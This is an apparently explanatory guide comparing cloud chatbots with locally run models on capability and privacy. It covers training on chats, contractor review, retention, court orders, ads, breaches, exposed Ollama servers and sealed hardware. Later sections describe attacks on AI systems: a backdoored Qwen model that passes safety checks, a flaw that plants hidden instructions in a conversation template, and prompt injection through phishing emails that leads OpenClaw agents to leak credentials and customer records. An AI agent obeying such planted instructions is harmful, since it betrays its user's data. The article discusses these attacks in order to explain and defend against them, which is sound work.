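A newer comparison suggests the gap is still about a year. *The LLM Time Machine* reports that Qwen 3.6 27B, released in April 2026, scored 86 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, the first cloud model to reach 86 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025, 13 months earlier. Different people ran the two tests, and a difference of one or two points would change the gap by months. Multiple-choice scores are also a poor measure of how well a model works as an agent.

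Local models have improved quickly, though. In September 2024, the best model that the same laptop could run had 72 billion parameters, scored 71 and wrote 8 tokens per second. The 2026 model is less than half the size, scores 15 points higher and writes nearly three times as fast. People who bought a powerful computer two years ago can now run a much better model on it for free, and next year's local models may manage tasks that current ones can't.

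### What a weaker model costs its user

For rewriting an email, summarising a page or answering a common question, a year's lag may make no visible difference. In the 2025 tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, even an 8-billion-parameter model gave an acceptable answer to more than half of single questions. The user can ask a cloud model when an answer is wrong, but only if they notice the mistake. A small model has less room to store facts, so its answers about obscure people, places or medicines deserve more checking.

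The loss of ability matters more for agents because they work in many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step has the same chance of success, and the agent never recovers from an error. A model that gets 99% of steps right would finish 0.99^100, or 37%, of its tasks, while one that gets 97% right would finish 5%. Real agents fix some of their errors, so the true difference is smaller, but a modest gap on single questions can still become a large one on long tasks.

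Anthropic's results for two successive versions of Fable show the same pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score rose from 65.6% for Fable 5.1 to 74.2% for Fable 5.2. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's, it rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. That score more than doubled in one version, and a model that runs on a laptop is several versions behind.

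On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months. If the rise was steady, open-weight models' seven-month lag would amount to a gap of about 36 percentage points.

Failures mainly waste the user's time. The laptop agent that Pham and colleagues tested on software repairs solved 19% of its tasks. If checking each attempt takes 10 minutes, the user spends about 53 minutes checking per solved task, compared with about 14 minutes for a cloud agent that solves 70%. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the extra 38 minutes cost about $13 per solved task, while one of Hausfather's prompts would cost about $1.80 in Fable 5.2 tokens.

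Newer local models would do better than the one in that study, and some jobs are quick to check. Tests can check a program in seconds, and a local agent can keep trying overnight at no charge beyond electricity. A local agent is much less worthwhile for work such as a research summary, where the user has to read everything to find out whether it is right.

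## What happens to what people type into a cloud chatbot?

The company that runs a cloud chatbot usually keeps each conversation, and it may train new models on it and let contractors read it. Courts can make the company hand over conversations, and several companies have exposed them by accident. All of this has happened. A chatbot could also repeat one user's secret to another user, but this is much less likely to happen to any one person.

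Users can switch some of this off, but the settings mostly limit the use of their text for training and advertising. They do little to protect it from courts, safety reviews or breaches, because the company still holds a copy.

### Who trains on chats

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford University team started from each company's main policy as it stood in May 2025, followed the links to other documents about its chatbot, and opened an account with each chatbot to find the policies that new users see. They labelled passages in the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each set of labels.

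All six companies appeared to train on their users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies don't mention the subject, so King and colleagues inferred its practice from a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may use people's interactions to improve its AI models. Their method can find only what companies disclose, and actual practice could be better or worse.

Anthropic changed its rules on training while the study was under way. Until September 2025, it trained on a chat only if the user had opted in. It then used a pop-up that, according to Anthropic (2025), required existing users to choose by October 8 if they wanted to keep using Claude. The company still describes training as something the user allows, while King and colleagues count the new system as training by default with an opt-out.

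In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Christakis, who holds a chair in the law of AI at the University of Grenoble Alpes, studied the chatbots' settings and screens as well as their policies.

Four of the six American companies also appear to train on children's chats, but the evidence is uneven. Google says it trains on the chats of teenagers who opt in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, King and colleagues inferred this because the companies accept users from the age of 13 and don't describe treating them differently. The inference is weakest for Amazon, because the study's summary table lists the company as not allowing under-18s to have accounts. Microsoft accepts teenagers but says it doesn't train on their chats. Anthropic bars anyone under 18 but doesn't check ages when people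 sign up.

Companies can train on more than what people type. Google and OpenAI said they might use files that people upload, and Meta said it used public-facing material from its other products, such as posts and photo captions. Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files and said it removed names, phone numbers and addresses before training. Removing those details helps, but much of the private information in a chat is in what people say about their lives. King and colleagues give the example of someone who reveals that they have HIV and that they caught it by injecting drugs.

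OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it trains on chats because real conversations make its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Users benefit from this. Developers also have a commercial reason to train on chats, because they have already collected most of the English text they can find on the web.

### Can a model repeat what someone typed?

Training teaches a model to predict the next token of the training text. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorize a particular string of text so well that it completes the string when someone types the beginning.

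To repeat a string exactly, the model has to pick the right token every time:

chance of exact repetition = chance of the right token at each step, multiplied over all the steps

If a model gives each correct token of a 10-token secret a 99% chance, it will produce the whole secret about 90% of the time (0.99^10). At 50% per token, it will succeed about once in 1,000 tries. A model that has only half learned a phone number will therefore usually get it wrong.

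In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a language model can repeat text it was trained on. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. About 600 were exact copies of training text. Some of these contained people's names and contact details, and some appeared in only one training document.

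Models are far more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that when a passage appeared 10 times in the training data, models produced it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once.

Modern commercial models memorise training data too. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* cites a study in which Stanford and Yale researchers got leading closed models to reproduce thousands of words of it. That text came from published books, though, and the web holds many copies of a popular book. A private chat probably enters the training data once, if at all.

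Other things also lower the risk for any one person. OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it trains its models not to repeat personal data. A stranger would also need to type something close to the words that came before the secret. The risk is higher for text that someone pastes in repeatedly, such as an email signature with a home address. For an ordinary conversation the risk is probably tiny, but outsiders can't calculate it because companies don't publish how often their models repeat users' chats.

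Christakis asked the five chatbots how likely they were to leak a researcher's unpublished ideas to other users. All five called the risk very low or extremely low, then recommended precautions, such as moving sensitive work to a local model. Christakis considers the contradiction telling, but it is weak evidence about the risk, since a chatbot can't inspect its developer's training process and mostly repeats general advice.

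### People who read chats

Human review is a more immediate privacy problem than memorisation. According to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They see prompts and sometimes whole conversations, and rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

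Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before review, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. King and colleagues write that contract workers at Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying information, and that the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

According to Cox, the contractors review chats to teach ChatGPT to flatter people less and to stop presenting itself as human. Many users would support those aims. Companies also need people to investigate abuse. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open a chat for four reasons: abuse or security incidents, customer support, legal matters, and improving its models. It says it logs every access.

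Few users seem to know what happens to their chats. Christakis found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read chats, but only Gemini puts a prominent warning in the chatbot itself. Christakis also cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

*OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Law360) reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about what happens to their chats. No court has yet decided these allegations. Under a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court, the company that collects personal data must tell users what happens to it. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) connects that ruling to the OpenAI case.

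### How long a deleted chat lasts

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's screen at once, but the company takes longer to erase its own copy and may keep some of it.

| Chatbot | How long the company keeps a chat | What can outlast deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Copies already separated from the account for training, chats needed for security or legal reasons, and files saved separately |
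| Claude | Up to 5 years if the user allows training | Chats the user rated with a thumbs up or down, for up to 5 years |
| Gemini | 18 months by default | Chats that a human reviewer has seen, for up to 3 years |
| Meta AI | As long as Meta says it needs it | No fixed limit |

The ChatGPT row comes from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Claude chats that users delete are erased within 30 days, even if the user had allowed training. The Gemini and Meta rows come from documents that King and colleagues read in 2025, and the companies may have changed those documents since.

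Companies can keep chats they flag as unsafe for longer. Christakis found that one provider may keep a flagged conversation for two years, and the scores its safety software gave that conversation for seven years.

A court can also override the deletion rules. In May 2025, OpenAI began keeping ChatGPT conversations it would normally have erased, because a court ordered it to in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers. These included deleted and temporary chats, according to VentureBeat. The publishers hoped the chats would contain evidence for their case. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed.

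The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of OpenAI's API, through which other programs send prompts to its models. It ended on September 26, 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI was still storing some chats dating from April to September 2025, under the control of a small legal and security team. It no longer had to keep conversations from the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

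In a separate dispute in the same case, a judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million older chats, with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

People who deleted their chats were using the strongest control OpenAI gave them, but for four months it didn't work. The order didn't affect business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their prompts at all.

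### Advertising

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, to logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. By August it had launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says the ads pay for wider free access. Christakis notes that Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign about being free of ads, and that Google's AI chief said in early 2026 that there were no plans for ads in Gemini.

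ChatGPT chooses ads partly based on what the user is discussing, so someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Ad personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it, and it can draw on past chats, stored memories and the ads the user has hidden or clicked.

OpenAI says that advertisers don't see users' chats but receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company adds that it doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to minors or place them near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

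An advertiser can still learn something from a click. If a lender aims an ad at people who are discussing debt, anyone who clicks it has probably been discussing debt, and the lender learns who they are if they fill in a form on its website. OpenAI may also receive data from advertisers about what users buy, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026).

OpenAI separately advertises its own products on other companies' sites. To do this, it gives social networks and advertising platforms identifiers such as a cookie number, an IP address or a scrambled version of the user's email address. OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations or uploaded files with these partners. Its sharing of identifiers may account for some of the outside traffic that Jazlan and colleagues recorded on 17 of 20 chatbot sites.

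In an August 2026 court filing, OpenAI argued that a user who sued over privacy had agreed to terms saying that it may disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). This legal defence doesn't show that prompts go to advertisers, but the terms probably allow more than most people think they agreed to.

The harm from chatbot advertising is mostly hypothetical so far. It is more certain that earning money from ads gives a company a new reason to keep and analyse what people tell its chatbot.

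### Courts and police

Lawyers already treat chats as ordinary evidence. *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026) reports that chatbot records are now among the relevant documents each side in an American civil case has to give the other, a process called discovery. *The Washington Post* found that a growing number of Americans have had their private chats made public in court, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

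Many people ask chatbots questions they would ask a lawyer, but chats usually lack privilege, the legal protection for conversations with a lawyer. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes how, in February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes drafted with Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave Heppner no good reason to expect confidentiality.

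The law isn't settled. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over records of using ChatGPT. The judge treated the records as the plaintiff's own preparation for the case, which has a separate protection. The outcome can depend on who used the chatbot and why, so a person with a legal problem can't be sure whether their chats will be protected.

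On December 3, 2026, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the ChatGPT logs of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and OpenAI had asked the court to keep the logs secret. The judge let only limited passages, such as advice on making weapons, stay secret, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

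OpenAI argued that the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts companies from disclosing users' electronic messages, protects ChatGPT logs. Corley found that the company had not shown this. If other courts agree, chats will have less protection than email. But the case is unusual because the user is dead, the press had already published many of the chats, and nobody in British Columbia had come forward to claim a privacy interest in them.

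Companies can also give chats to the police without a court order. OpenAI's policy lets it share personal data with authorities to comply with the law, prevent illegal activity or protect the public. It can also do so if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's critics wanted it to share more. The company had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and Altman later apologised for that. Lawsuits like these could push companies to report more users, including some who were writing fiction or venting.

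Most people will never have their chats read in court. But for someone going through a divorce, a dispute with an employer or a criminal investigation, this may be the most serious privacy risk, because the person asking for the chats is an opponent with a reason to use them.

### Breaches and public links

Chatbot companies have exposed users' data through software faults, unprotected databases and badly designed sharing features.

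- In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI said that it might also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.
- In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem, but outsiders don't know whether anyone else had copied the data first.
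- In August 2025 *Forbes* reported that Google's search engine had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Users had pressed a share button, which created a public web page for the chat.

OpenAI had also let search engines find some shared ChatGPT conversations, but removed the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon let search engines find shared Nova chats too, though without the user's name. A shared link should be treated as a public page, because anyone who receives it can pass it on.

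The DeepSeek and Grok cases involved the text of conversations, which can be more damaging than a leaked password because people can't change what they said. Memory features increase the potential harm. If a chatbot has gathered facts about someone's health, work and family over several years, anyone who breaks into the account can get a summary of them.

### Connected apps, employers and other people's data

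People increasingly connect chatbots to their email, calendars and file storage, which brings text from those services into the chat. According to OpenAI, disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't remove what the chat has already used, so the user has to delete the conversation as well.

Anthropic doesn't train on the raw contents of a connected service such as Google Drive, but it may train on text that the user copies from there into the conversation. This distinction is reasonable, but a user who pastes a colleague's letter into a chat may not realise that Anthropic may train on it.

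User data can also leave the chatbot. ChatGPT may use its memories of a user when it writes a query to send to an outside search company. Christakis found that Gemini and Grok are each part of a wider group of services, so what a user reveals in a chat can pass automatically to another service.

The administrators of a ChatGPT business workspace may also be able to open the conversations of anyone in it. If someone signs up with a work email address, OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists.

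Some of the data belongs to people who have never used a chatbot. If a user chooses to connect their phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads the address book and checks who else has an account. It can later tell the user when another contact joins.

### Business and API accounts

Companies that pay for chatbots get better privacy terms than the public. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or its API unless the customer chooses to share it. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, because paying organisations get privacy by default while ordinary users have to turn it on in the settings. A paid Plus subscription is a consumer account, so the business terms don't apply to it.

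OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete API prompts and replies within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists exceptions for legal duties, enforcing its rules, and services that store files at the customer's request.

Some organisations negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider processes prompts without storing them. This is the strongest contractual protection, but it no longer covers Anthropic's most capable models, the Mythos class. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and replies for these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, and organisations with zero-retention agreements have to turn retention on before they can use them. Anthropic says it needs the data for safety work because these models could do more damage in the wrong hands.

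Individuals can use the API too. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on API chats, and it deletes them within 30 days. Its cheapest GPT-6 model would cost a moderate user as little as 39 cents a month. However, the program that connects to the API may keep its own copy of each chat, so that program's terms matter too.

### What the settings stop

ChatGPT has the most detailed set of controls, and none of them covers everything.

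| Setting | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off training | Training on new chats, and human review to improve the models | Storage, and review for abuse, support or legal reasons |
| Temporary chat | Saved history, new memories, training and ads | Storage for up to 30 days, and use of old memories unless the user turns personalisation off |
| Turning off ad personalisation | Use of past chats and memories to choose ads | Ads based on the current chat |
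| Going ad-free on the free plan | Ads | Use of the chatbot, with fewer messages and tools |
| Turning off marketing sharing | Sending identifiers to advertising platforms for targeting | Sharing with companies that help run the service |

If a user who has opted out of training rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Christakis found that at least two providers make this exception without warning users when they click. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on the full environment it works in, and changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it.

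Claude users can opt out of having their chats used for training, and Anthropic says it never uses incognito chats to improve Claude. But Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that, even when a user has opted out, the company may use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models that detect misuse.

Gemini users can keep most of their chats out of training by turning off a setting called Keep Activity. But this also generally stops Gemini from saving the chats, so users can't easily return to a long piece of work. Meta offered no clear way to opt out of training when King and colleagues read its policies in 2025.

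Opting out of training also applies only to later conversations. OpenAI doesn't promise to withdraw old ones, and deleting an old chat doesn't remove a copy that the company has already separated from the user's account. Someone who wants to keep a subject out of training has to change the setting or open a temporary chat before bringing it up.

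## How much privacy does a local model give?

A local model protects chats well from companies, but poorly from anyone who can get into the user's computer. No provider receives the text, so none can train on it, have contractors read it, use it to choose ads, expose it in a breach or be ordered by a court to hand it over.

A programmer recorded the network traffic of a computer running Ollama and found that prompts stayed on the machine (Ganglani, 2026, *Local LLM Privacy Risk*). Ollama and LM Studio both say their software keeps prompts on the user's machine.

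A court can still order the user to hand over chats. In an American civil case, relevant files on a laptop are evidence just as a provider's records are. But the user learns of the request and can contest it, and no company has a second copy in its data centre.

### What the apps still send

LM Studio sends its maker the app version, the operating system and the user's IP address when it checks for updates, according to LM Studio (2026). The company also receives anonymised searches for models. It says the app has no telemetry (automatic usage reports), but it uses the update checks to learn what hardware and software its users have.

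Ollama may collect the app version, the number of requests, the IP address and details of model downloads. This data doesn't include what people type, but it does show that someone at that address runs local AI, and possibly which models they chose.

Ganglani also found that some programs that connect to a local model send a "fingerprint" of the computer. If they send it with the request, the fingerprint matters mainly when the model runs on someone else's machine.

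Cloud features are a bigger risk because they send the text itself. Datawookie shows that once someone has signed in to Ollama's cloud, other programs on the computer can use the cloud models through the local Ollama address without a password. A program set to use "localhost" may therefore still send chats to a data centre. LM Studio also sells cloud models, and promises that neither it nor its suppliers keep the text.

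Web search also sends text out. Both companies run it as a cloud service, and the model usually writes the query. If the user has mentioned their age, town and diagnosis, all three could end up in the query. The search company doesn't get the rest of the conversation, but the query may contain what the user most wanted to hide.

Other apps mix local and cloud processing differently. Raycast, an app for launching programs and searching a computer, can use a local model through Ollama. According to Raycast's *Local Models*, prompts and replies then stay on the machine, but image generation runs on the company's servers. Chat history also goes to those servers if the user has turned on Cloud Sync.

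### Chats on the disk

Local programs often save chats as plain text that anyone with access to the disk can read. To test how much an investigator could recover, Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, gave the same 10 prompts to LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp on Windows and Linux, shut the computer down normally and searched a copy of the disk.

| Program | What the disk held afterwards |
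|---|---|
| LM Studio | All 10 prompts and all the replies, with times and the name of the model |
| Ollama, used from the command line | All 10 prompts, but no replies |
| llama.cpp, with the prompt in the launch command | All the prompts, in the computer's history of typed commands |
| llama.cpp, in interactive mode | No prompts |

LM Studio, the easiest program to use, left the most data behind. It can also keep copies of files that people attach to a chat, even after they delete the chat, and it may store text from a document whose original is gone. It separately records requests that other programs send to the model.

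Ollama's command-line history doesn't include prompts typed into other programs, but those programs may keep their own history. Many store chats in a small database, and Murtuza notes that investigators can sometimes recover deleted messages from these databases.

The test used software from August 2025, so the details may have changed. It also assumed that the disk wasn't encrypted. Full-disk encryption, which current Windows, Mac and Linux systems offer in some form, makes these files unreadable to someone who steals a laptop that is switched off. It doesn't protect them once the owner has unlocked the computer, whether by choice or under pressure.

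Backups can also undo the protection. LM Studio keeps chats in the user's home folder, so a service that backs up the whole folder online uploads the chats too. The backup company then holds them, perhaps along with several old versions.

Malware can copy the same files from an unlocked computer. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) describes a case from February in which malware took configuration files, keys to other services and memory logs from OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines. Cloud users face a similar risk, because malware can steal the login to their chatbot account.

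### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama runs as a server that other programs on the computer can call. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, according to Ollama's *FAQ*. People who want to reach their model from a phone or a second laptop often change one setting, and the server then accepts requests from other devices without asking for a password.

At home, this normally opens the model only to devices on the same Wi-Fi, because the router blocks connections from outside. Ganglani points out that an old port-forwarding rule, perhaps one set up for a game, can expose the model to the whole internet. A rented server may have no router to block outside connections.

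Researchers have counted the open servers several times, with very different results:

| Date | Open Ollama servers | How researchers counted them |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,139 | Cisco Talos, using Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet |
| September 2025 | 10,600 | Censys, scanning every port |
| 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 | SentinelLABS and Censys, counting every address seen at least once |
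| April 2026 | over 25,000 | The same Shodan search as in September |
| May 2026 | about 300,000 | An estimate by the security company Cyera |
| November 10, 2026 | 7,675 | Rapid7, in a one-day scan |

The two Shodan figures come from insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, which attributes part of the rise to better detection by Shodan. In Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), only about 1,500 of the 10,600 servers answered a test prompt. In SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, more than a third of the 175,108 addresses appeared only once, and about 23,000 kept reappearing. Home internet addresses also change, so a count taken over a long period can include the same computer several times.

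The counts vary too much to show a trend. Without Cyera's much higher estimate, they suggest thousands to tens of thousands of open servers on a given day. The people running these servers are probably a small share of those who run local models, but nobody has reliably counted how many people do.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers Rapid7 examined (54.8%) had signs of outside access in their lists of models. Some lists included models fetched from unknown addresses. On 55 servers, model names contained paths to sensitive files, such as password files, which suggests that intruders were after those files. Rapid7 had no proof that they got them.

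An intruder can use the model, add or copy models, and raise the owner's electricity bill. If the owner has signed in to Ollama's cloud, the intruder may be able to use that account too. Of the servers, 79% listed at least one cloud model.

Access to an open server doesn't automatically include past chats, but a software flaw can expose them. In May 2026, Cyera published details of a flaw called "Bleeding Llama", which let an outsider read parts of an Ollama server's memory, including other people's conversations. Ollama had already fixed it in version 0.17.1, released in February (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). Anyone still running an older version on an open server is at risk.

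### Tampered models

A model file consists mostly of numbers, and a model that only chats has no way to send anything over the internet. Tampering with such a model mainly changes what it writes. Ganglani describes a video in which a YouTuber modified a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. The model still passed 50 out of 50 standard safety checks, so a user is unlikely to notice such a change by trying a few questions.

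A malicious file could also exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. Bleeding Llama, for example, was a flaw in the part of Ollama that loads model files.

Someone can also tamper with a model after the user has installed it. In August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in one Windows setup of NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running agents. A malicious webpage could reach the user's Ollama server and change the template that wraps every conversation. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the page could add hidden instructions that would stay in place for every later chat. This matters most if the model can read files or send messages.

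### Agents that run at home

People often call an agent "local" when only part of it is. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and keeps its files there, but the user can connect it to a cloud model. Whatever the agent reads, such as an email or a bank statement, then goes to the model's provider. With a local model, no provider receives this data, but the agent can still send data to somebody else.

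OpenClaw can clear an inbox, send emails and check its user in for flights, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation*. To do this, it needs access to the user's accounts and the internet. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains that a stranger can put instructions for such an agent in an email or webpage. Because a language model can't reliably distinguish these from its user's instructions, the agent may follow them and send private data to the stranger.

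Running the model at home doesn't remove any of the three conditions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested a live OpenClaw agent in 12 attack scenarios with four leading cloud models and concluded that the weaknesses came from the agent's design, whichever model it used. The test didn't include a small local model, but there is little reason to expect one to resist the attacks better.

The company Varonis tested OpenClaw, an agent running on models from Google and OpenAI, with fake phishing emails and invented company data. In two scenarios the agent gave away sensitive information, including login keys and customer records, according to OffSeq's *OpenClaw AI agent found falling for phishing attacks, spills user data*. Stricter instructions blocked some attacks but failed when the agent needed to verify the sender's identity.

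Real users have had data leaked or stolen too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* reports that more than 900 OpenClaw installations were open to the internet without a password and leaked keys to other services and conversation histories in plain text. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) also records malicious add-ons that stole sensitive information from many users.

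OpenClaw's first version with a control panel came out on January 5, 2026, and six days later Censys found two panels on the public internet. By April 7 it had found 85,478 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). A visible panel doesn't necessarily let strangers in, so this figure isn't a count of leaks.

Leaks from an agent are also harder to notice than leaks from a chatbot. A person who pastes a letter into a chat knows they did it, but an agent has the user's login details and makes its own requests, and people rarely check each one (*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, 2026).

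A user can reduce the danger by removing one of the three conditions. An agent with no internet access can summarise private files but can't send them anywhere. An agent that searches the web can run under a separate computer account that contains no private files. Requiring approval before an agent sends anything also helps, if the user reads what they approve.

### Open models on someone else's servers

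Many people want more privacy than an ordinary chatbot gives but don't have a computer that can run a good model. They can use an open-weight model through a hosting company, so that their text doesn't go to the model's developer.

People who use a cloud model have to trust the host, and often its suppliers. Ollama may use outside companies to run its cloud models, and reserves the right to share information when the law requires it. Experts can study a model whose weights are published, but they can't tell from the weights whether the server keeps a copy of the prompt.

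Many hosts promise zero retention, as some makers of closed models do for their business customers. A provider that keeps nothing has no old chats to lose or hand over. But its servers still process the text unencrypted, and an outsider can't see whether they delete it. A business can negotiate a contract, ask for an audit and sue if the provider breaks the contract, but a private customer usually has only the privacy policy, which the company can change.

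### Sealed hardware

Some services try to make it technically difficult for the operator to read the data they process. They run the software in an enclave, a part of a chip that the rest of the server can't read. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which software is running there, which is called remote attestation. A phone or laptop can refuse to send data unless that statement matches software it trusts.

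Apple's version, Private Cloud Compute, handles requests too demanding for the user's device. Apple promises that it doesn't keep the data after answering, that its own administrators have no special access to it, and that an attacker can't single out one user's requests. In June 2026 it announced that it would also run the system on Google's servers, with chips from Nvidia and Intel.

This means the user has to trust more companies, but Apple has tried to limit how much. For parts that could leak data if someone tampered with them, it requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection, give researchers access to working machines in a research mode and pay them for finding flaws. Apple also said that the full protections on Google's servers would arrive gradually over the summer,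 so the early service was less protected than the final design.

Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for Pixel phones. Google explains in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that it used to process very sensitive data, such as encrypted messages and screen contents, on the device, but now wants to use larger models than a phone can run.

Google paid the security company NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. They concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) that it protects users well from a dishonest Google employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose their data.

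This is because the phone relies on Google to check the servers. The phone encrypts the request so that only a server with the right key can read it, and Google's own systems check a server's attestation before letting it use that key. If Google approved altered software, the phone couldn't detect it. Google published digital fingerprints of its server software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation later.

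The review didn't cover the phone apps or the AMD technology behind some of the enclaves. It found that attackers might be able to identify users from the timing of their requests, though the consultants considered this hard to do. Google replied that traffic from many users makes this kind of attack difficult.

Every current service requires trust in the maker of its chips. In theory a computer can calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Anderson and colleagues say AI models need millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle today.

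Independent services, such as Tinfoil and Confer, also use sealed hardware for chatbots. Users have to trust the chip maker and the company's software. Experts can check part of this using published code and attestation, but most customers will rely on someone else having checked. A small company may also have had fewer outside reviews than Apple or Google.

### Three people with different worries

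The best option depends on the user's threat model, meaning whom they want to keep data from and what those people can do. The table compares three cases.

| Option | Hiding a health question from advertisers | A lawyer with client files | Someone who fears a search of their device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud chatbot | Weak: the company keeps the chat, and its website may share some data | Poor: staff may read the files, and a court may demand them | Poor: the app shows old chats, and the company has a copy |
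| Hosted model with zero retention | Good, if the host and the app carry no advertising | Good with a suitable contract | Depends on whether the app saves chats on the device |
| Sealed hardware | Good | Strong against the provider's staff, but the firm still needs suitable terms | Depends on whether the app saves chats on the device |
| Local model, usual settings | Very good, with web search off | Strong against outsiders, weak if someone steals an unencrypted laptop | Poor: the device may hold every chat in plain text |
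| Local model, encrypted disk, no saved chats | Very good, with web search off | Strongest | Good if the computer is off and the owner doesn't unlock it |

For the person with the health question, almost anything except an ordinary chatbot account gives enough privacy, because advertisers buy and collect data but don't break into laptops. The larger risk may come afterwards, if the person looks up the same condition in a normal browser or clicks on an ad for a treatment.

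With a local model, the lawyer doesn't have to worry about a breach or a curious employee at the AI company, or about an opponent getting a court order for the company's records. The lawyer's own computer becomes the weak point, so it needs encryption, and LM Studio's stored copies of client documents need to be deleted along with the originals. If the job is too hard for a local model, a business service with a zero-retention contract is a reasonable second choice. It also gives the lawyer a better argument for confidentiality than a consumer account does, though courts haven't settled the question.

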